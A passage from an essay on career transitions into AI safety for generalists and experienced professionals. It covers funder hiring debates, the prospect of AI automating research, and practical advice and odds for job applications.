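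Muehlhauser replied that general grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university, and named four colleagues who had started that way. He added that Coefficient could hire only a limited number of them without more managers. Hazell said he hadn't meant to describe seniority as a requirement, though he still thought senior people were scarcer. Another commenter, Jenna Parr, pointed out that all four colleagues had gone to Harvard or Oxford. So recent graduates can get these jobs, but the examples don't tell us much about a typical graduate's chances.

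Later events strengthened Alexander's complaint. Coefficient had extended its deadline because of "insufficient applications". In June, a pseudonymous commenter posted what appeared to be the rejection email. According to the email, Coefficient had received over 1,500 applications for its grantmaker and senior generalist jobs, and successful candidates tended to have prior exposure to AI safety, biosecurity or a related field and to propose good projects to fund. Presumably Coefficient had wanted more applications from people like that. An advertisement that put those requirements first might have saved many other people the time they spent applying.

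Alexander's other objection was that finding good grants didn't seem very hard. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, including Tarbell and METR, which tests AI models. SFF gives out millions after hiring people to investigate for only a month or two, and Alexander asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if that works.

Muehlhauser said a good organisation may still have a funding gap because it wants money from other donors, because extra money would do less good than Coefficient's other options, or because its request is waiting in the queue. (Julia Wise, another commenter, noted Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five.) Muehlhauser also said most of the new staff's time would go on strategy and active grantmaking, which takes far longer than responding to applications. This is a fair reply about that kind of work, but it doesn't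 apply to the queue. If organisations Coefficient already trusts are waiting because nobody has time to read their requests, Coefficient could spend less time on each request.

Marcus Abramovitch tried some arithmetic. He extrapolated from earlier estimates to get about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety, and assumed 50 grantmakers:

1,400 workers ÷ 50 grantmakers = 28 workers per grantmaker.

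If an average organisation has ten staff, there are about three organisations for each grantmaker, which doesn't sound like many. Many of the 1,400 people work at AI companies or in government, so they don't need grants.

A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as cb replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio leaves out people who would work on AI safety if somebody funded them. Abramovitch countered that the ratio must matter to some extent, because at one grantmaker per worker, some grantmakers should obviously do the work themselves. He also thought having more money than good projects might be a reason for grantmakers to start projects instead of hiring more grantmakers.

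The number of workers per grantmaker is very uncertain. It would be more like 60 if we used the few thousand researchers that Kairos and Constellation mention. But cb's point about potential workers is stronger. We can use the number of existing organisations to estimate how much work it takes to review them, but it is of very little use for estimating how much work it takes to start new ones.

Another commenter, Buhl, asked why funders didn't just review grants less rigorously. Hazell answered that they already seemed to be less rigorous than a year earlier, but admitted that this didn't fully answer the question. Funders can't drop review entirely, because someone has to check that each grant is legal and follows the donor's wishes, and the paperwork grows with the number of grants, even small ones. A careless grant can also do harm, for example by paying for a campaign that backfires.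 Still, these are weak reasons to spend weeks on a renewal for an organisation with a long record, and funders could pay outside experts to do some of the reviewing, as funders in other fields do.

In the same discussion, Aaron Scher pointed out that if there is lots of money and there are few strong applicants, more people to read applications won't help much. In that case, more grantmakers are useful only if they can create good projects by finding founders and persuading them to start. Scher wanted evidence that this works, because in his experience building up a field is very hard.

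There is some evidence, but funders chose most of it. In one case, Coefficient quickly gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company, and they started a new organisation. A Coefficient grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that both had other offers, so Coefficient would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly. Hazell says that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe. That may be true, but we can't tell how often the approach works from a list of successes that leaves out the failures.

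So the shortage is probably real for people who can spot a gap, judge a founder and persuade that founder to act. It's much less clear that funders need more people to assess ordinary applications. The $30 million figure may not apply to someone who likes reading proposals but dreads approaching strangers with a business idea.

### Will AI replace researchers first?

Kairos and Constellation suggest that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work in the field. If so, that would be a reason to choose work such as running programmes over research.

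Some of this is already happening. Teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research that the way they worked had completely changed in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build whole features on their own. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical tasks, and more people with judgement, good research ideas and the ability to work with others. That forecast dates from late 2025, and the change may come sooner. By May 2026, Muehlhauser was reporting that many employees of leading AI companies expected full automation of AI research and development within a year or two.

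But the interviews are better evidence of a difference between junior and senior work than of one between research and work with people. Senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, because they noticed when the AI had designed something badly. The same could be true in operations. An AI system can draft a budget, a job advertisement or a fellowship timetable, and an experienced manager will be better at seeing what's wrong with it. A junior operations assistant who mostly drafts and schedules may have no more job security than a junior programmer.

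AI is changing non-technical work too. The freelance web designer mentioned above became interested in AI safety after worrying about what AI was doing to web design, and used an AI coding tool to build one of the sites. 80,000 Hours uses automated screening for its advice calls, a task close to a recruiter's job. But people who run fellowships have generally been sceptical of letting AI review CVs, except to reject obvious mismatches.

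The tasks that seem hardest to hand over to AI are those where people care who does them. A legislator may want to meet a person they can trust, and a founder may leave a good job because someone they respect asked them to. Faster research could increase the need for this work, since somebody would have to explain the results to governments and persuade them to act. This is plausible, but Kairos and Constellation don't compare how quickly AI is taking over the two kinds of work, and MATS Research hasn't formally checked how accurate its 2024 forecasts were.

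Timing also weakens the argument. If AI automates most research within two years, a person who needs 18 months to find a job in operations will have at most six months in it before then. Kairos and Constellation reply that motivated people can learn quickly. That may be true, but getting hired can take much longer than learning.

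## How to get hired, and where applications fail

Careers organisations and people who have made the move recommend roughly the same order: learn the basics, choose a role, produce evidence of skill, meet people, try a contract or volunteer project, then apply. Setting a budget of time and money in advance is also worthwhile, though it's hard to do well without knowing how long these steps take.

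### Learning the basics and choosing a role

Experienced professionals often apply for an AI safety job that fits their background, write a few short answers about the field, and get a vague rejection. 80,000 Hours says that many of them failed to show that they understood the employer's priorities, and it gives three reasons why employers demand context from senior operations and strategy staff:

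1. Senior staff need to know why an organisation makes its decisions. They may have to choose which media outlets to work with, draw up a budget that allows for rapid AI progress, or stand in for the chief executive. One expert would give up several years of management experience for a candidate who could do that.
2. People do better work, and enjoy it more, when they believe in the organisation's mission.
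3. Much of the field's knowledge is unwritten and takes time to absorb, and existing staff feel too busy to teach it.

Believing in the mission means sharing the organisation's goals, which reading can't guarantee. Lack of time for training is as much the employer's problem as the applicant's, and some organisations now run reading groups for new staff or send them to conferences.

People disagree about how long it takes to learn enough context to work in AI safety. Several interviewees in *AI safety is maturing* (Uladzislau Linnik and Enisa Ismaili, 2026) said a competent senior professional can learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, who learned enough in weeks and proved very effective. Chris Leong, the former head of AI Safety ANZ,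 doubted that this was typical. Leong thought learning that fast would take a lot of individual mentoring, which hardly anyone provides, and suspected that people who say otherwise have low standards.

Neither side has much evidence. Linnik and Ismaili contacted about 20 organisations and got seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply. Few of the participants came from technical organisations. They were also trying to move into AI safety at their own expense and had started with the idea of creating a fellowship for generalists, so, as they acknowledge, they had reasons to find a gap in the existing routes. Leong had only managed a tiny team. My guess is no better than theirs, but the disagreement may come from differences between jobs. Someone who meets officials can rely on skills they already have, but selecting research fellows requires judging the field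 itself.

It helps to choose a role before doing much reading, because roles require different amounts of knowledge. A finance manager might need only an introductory course, while a would-be programme manager should be able to explain why a particular employer runs one programme and not another. Employers differ too. 80,000 Hours contrasts MIRI, whose detailed view of AI risk affects all its work, with CSET, which covers many research areas and has less of a shared view.

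### Producing evidence of skill

A CV is a poor way to show knowledge of AI safety, so 80,000 Hours advises applicants to write about the subject. Several hiring managers told its staff that they find it easier to advance candidates who have written about AI safety online. A book review or a response to recent news would be enough. Applicants who are nervous about publishing can use a pseudonym or attach a private sample to their applications, though that won't help them meet people. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them*, a guide connected with the Generator Residency, also recommends public writing as a fast way to build a track record.

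Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, doubted that following this advice was a good use of most people's time, especially for specialists in operations. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, agreed. He thought applicants should instead show that they had already done well at the kind of work they wanted, which for most jobs isn't writing. He made an exception for recruiting, because a recruiter's skill is hard to see from outside and an article about recruiting might be one of the better ways to show it.

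West is surely right about what predicts good work. But an application first has to pass a screening in which a hiring manager may spend between 30 seconds and five minutes on a CV. A well-run trade fair shows the manager that an applicant can organise events, but not how much context they have.

For most jobs, an applicant can deal with both problems by doing a small piece of relevant work and describing it briefly. A would-be events manager could host a discussion evening on AI risk, then write a page about whom they invited, what it cost and what they would change. This takes a few evenings and doesn't require blogging regularly. People who want to work in communications or policy research should probably publish more, since writing is a large part of those jobs.

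### Meeting people

Four of Linnik and Ismaili's participants said outright that personal connections were the most common way of hiring, and all but one of the others implied it. According to the notice for *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, hiring also depends mostly on referrals and familiarity with the field. Some of this is probably cliquishness, but West's attempts to word an advertisement show another cause. He wanted to ask for highly skilled generalists, but he thought that "senior" suggests years served, "if you can do X" mostly tests self-confidence, and "if you have done X" excludes people who could learn. Referrals from people he trusts avoid these problems, but they also mean he never hires outside his circle.

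One participant from a small, established research organisation said that finding generalists wasn't one of its main problems, because it had filled its latest operations vacancy through a referral. Referrals work well for that employer, but qualified people outside its network may never have known about the job.

It helps applicants to get to know people in the field. A weekend at an Effective Altruism Global conference can include dozens of one-to-one conversations, and 80,000 Hours also recommends sending people short emails that mention their work and explain why the sender chose them. It's best not to ask anything that two minutes of searching would answer.

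Some of this may become more formal. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database in which organisations share information, with consent, about job applicants and past participants in their programmes. It could help strong runners-up whom few employers know, but it could also spread one employer's poor opinion to the others. Candidates may therefore want to check their profiles, which Kairos says they can always do.

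### Contracts, volunteering and two cases

Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that contract work is an underused, low-risk option, because the employer sees the person's work before offering a job. But contracts can be hard to find, and so can suitable volunteer projects. In a month of searching in autumn 2025, Linnik found 14 unpaid opportunities where he thought he could help. Only five came from groups that had asked for volunteers, and only three of those matched his speciality, building organisations. None of the three projects had an owner, so a volunteer would have had to lead it.

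Marais, the freelance web designer mentioned earlier, started moving towards AI safety in late 2025. She ran user research for AISafety.com, led the redesign of its events page, and rebranded and rebuilt the IAIGA.org website. She also took a short BlueDot course, booked two careers calls and went to a conference in London, while keeping her commercial clients. By June 2026, after six months of this, she had promising leads but no confirmed contract.

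Moukaddem's *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* describes a more successful job search. Moukaddem had run a school in Abu Dhabi for ten years, then worked in evaluation and consulting. Over a year of trying to enter the field, Moukaddem logged more than 170 actions. About 40% were job applications and work tests, and the rest were split equally between study, meeting people and small projects, such as mentoring the director of an AI safety organisation every week. A governance think tank offered Moukaddem a research manager's job in June 2025, but both sides agreed it didn't suit Moukaddem's work-life balance. In July, Moukaddem became an adviser at Successif through a referral from a contact. Ten months earlier, the two had co-hosted a conference meet-up on handling difficult conversations.

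It would be easy to conclude that Moukaddem had the better strategy. But the first event on Moukaddem's list took place in April 2024, 14 months before the first offer. Six months in, Moukaddem was also working for free and had no job, so Marais may simply have been at an earlier stage. Moukaddem was on a self-funded sabbatical as well, while Marais had to earn a living, and an organisation that needs a full-time adviser may need a web designer for only a few weeks a year. (Moukaddem warns readers about survivorship bias. The job also consists of advising other people on their careers, so it doesn't tell us much about a former principal's chances at, say, a policy group.)

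Marais had heard "whispers of exploitation", as people who need unpaid work to get paid work end up working for employers who expect sacrifices for the cause. Volunteers can protect themselves a little by agreeing in advance on a finished product, an end date, permission to show the work to others and a person who will give a reference. An organisation that won't agree to these terms probably won't offer them a paid job.

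### Programmes for newcomers

According to the guide to generalist projects, the biggest drop-off comes after people have learned about AI safety but before they have any work to show. Several new programmes try to help people at that stage.

The Generator Residency paid its 27 residents $6,000 a month in summer 2026 and covered their housing and travel. About 1,500 people applied, so fewer than 2% got in. Kairos has since called the first cohort successful, but doesn't report how many residents found jobs. It counts around 80 people who took full-time AI safety jobs after any of its programmes, but these include SPAR, a large research training scheme, so the figure is of little use for judging an operations manager's prospects.

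Experienced professionals who can't spend a summer in Berkeley might prefer something like the Lateral Workshop, a three-day event that two Generator residents organised there in September. According to *Announcing Lateral Workshop for experienced professionals*, the organisers covered travel, meals and accommodation, and promised check-ins afterwards. They wanted people who had a working knowledge of AI safety and had done well in their current careers. Kairos also plans to run workshops for mid-career people.

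The Centre for Effective Altruism's career bootcamp is easier to fit around a job. *Make your high-impact career pivot* describes a free online course of 20 to 30 hours, spread over four weekdays or two weekends, in which participants draft real applications and get feedback on their plans. One version is for operations professionals and organisational leaders. *Career Bootcamp Lead*, a 2026 job advertisement from the Centre, says that 137 people graduated in the first year and that the latest launch drew 1,818 applications. It names GovAI and Coefficient Giving among graduates' employers, but doesn't say how many of the 137 changed jobs. Participants in a recent bootcamp gave it 8.9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. The bootcamp also covers causes such as animal welfare, so not all its successes are in AI safety.

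Smaller experiments include BlueDot's *Context Week*, now finished, which brought 24 people to Berkeley for four days of reading, debate and career planning. Another, Gen Stream, offers one-week projects in London for people early in their careers, partly because Generator is in the US and runs only once a year.

With so few placement results available, applicants can best judge whether a programme is worth trying by what they would have to give up to take part. A free weekend course is worth trying even if it helps only slightly, but it isn't worth giving up a job or a flat in the hope of getting into Generator.

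### Applying

Linnik and Ismaili found that employers have no shared criteria for choosing generalists. Some look first for commitment to the mission and expect to teach the rest, while others look first for professional skill and assume that anyone willing to accept the salary cares about the mission. One employer can therefore be eager to interview an applicant whom another would overlook. Some managers may also mistake a newcomer's unfamiliar vocabulary for a lack of commitment, so it's worth explaining plainly in the application why AI risk matters to you.

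Employers consistently give work tests the most weight when hiring for operations roles. This should help outsiders, because a good budget or event plan shows ability whatever the applicant's background. One organisation later told Linnik and Ismaili in an interview that candidates with impressive operations CVs had done surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background had excelled. But tests can be badly designed. One applicant was tested on different skills from those in the job description.

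Recruiters also complained about CVs that matched the advertisement too closely to be genuine. Some applicants couldn't discuss their listed experience on a call. AI tools make this kind of tailoring easy. A less perfect CV, full of details the applicant can talk about, is probably safer.

How many applications might it take? Between 12 August and 17 September 2025, Linnik found 25 generalist jobs in AI safety that suited his skills on four job boards. At that rate, 100 suitable jobs would appear in just under five months. If each application has the same chance *p* of leading to an offer, and the results are independent, then the chance of at least one offer from *n* applications is:

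1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table uses three illustrative values of *p*. The lowest is the average applicant's chance when 300 people apply for one job.

| Applications | 1 in 300 each | 1% each | 3% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8% | 22% | 53% |
| 50 | 15% | 39% | 78% |
| 100 | 28% | 63% | 95% |

Judging by Moukaddem's log, about 68 applications and work tests led to two offers, a success rate of roughly 3%. Most people's rate is probably lower, since this comes from one person who succeeded.

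The assumption that applications are independent is also too generous. The Lateral Workshop's organisers point out that the field is insular enough for rejections to be correlated, so whatever put off one employer may put off the next. If half of applicants have a 6% chance each time and the other half have no chance because they lack something every employer wants, the average is still 3%. But a random applicant's chance of getting at least one offer from 100 applications falls from 95% to about 50%.

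In that example, someone who has made 25 applications without an offer has about an 82% chance of being in the hopeless half. They would do better to find out what is missing than to send another 75. Employers rarely give useful feedback, so the stage at which they reject someone may be the best clue. Repeated rejections before any interview suggest a problem with context or with the CV, while failed work tests suggest a problem with the skill or the choice of role.

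### Setting a limit on time and money

At four hours each, 100 applications take 400 hours, or about 19 hours a week over five months, not counting any reading, volunteering or conferences. A single hiring round can also take months. One senior professional told Linnik and Ismaili about an eight-stage process that lasted eight months, for a job managing a small team.

Karen Maria Alston, who was making a move similar to Marais's, wondered whether the field was selecting people who can manage long periods of uncertainty rather than those who would contribute most. One of her career mentors was leaving because they had family obligations and needed an income. Seven of the 18 experienced professionals in Linnik and Ismaili's later interviews no longer felt that carrying on was sustainable. Three interviewees had won career transition grants or paid fellowships, but outsiders can find the grants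 hard to understand and apply for.

Relocation excludes people for similar reasons. Three months in Berkeley with free housing may suit a recent graduate but isn't much use to someone with a mortgage and two children at school. Marais asked for programmes that don't involve moving away for months.

Older applicants may also face ageism. West said that putting "senior" in a job title discourages talented young people and attracts "untalented old people". Another commenter, Brittany Miller, said this hinted at ageism, and that many people at a BlueDot session she attended believed they were experiencing it. West replied that he was not reluctant to hire older people, had more than 20 years' experience himself, and only wanted a word that meant skill without implying age.

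Nobody in that exchange had data on who gets rejected. One of Linnik and Ismaili's participants said colleagues in AI safety were much younger than in any other sector they had worked in, so interviewers could find long careers elsewhere harder to assess. Several people told a public health worker with over 20 years' experience, mostly in government, that former government staff were too rigid for AI safety. Yet her work had often involved tackling new problems without enough information. An applicant in her position should probably give an example of that before listing job titles.

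A reasonable limit for the search might be six months of evenings, 25 careful applications and a fixed sum for travel and courses, all set before the first rejection. Interviews, good work tests or paid contracts would justify continuing, but compliments and encouraging calls wouldn't, since Marais had plenty of both. It makes sense for most people to keep their current job while they search, and anyone who wants to leave should first work out how they would manage if the search took as long as Moukaddem's.
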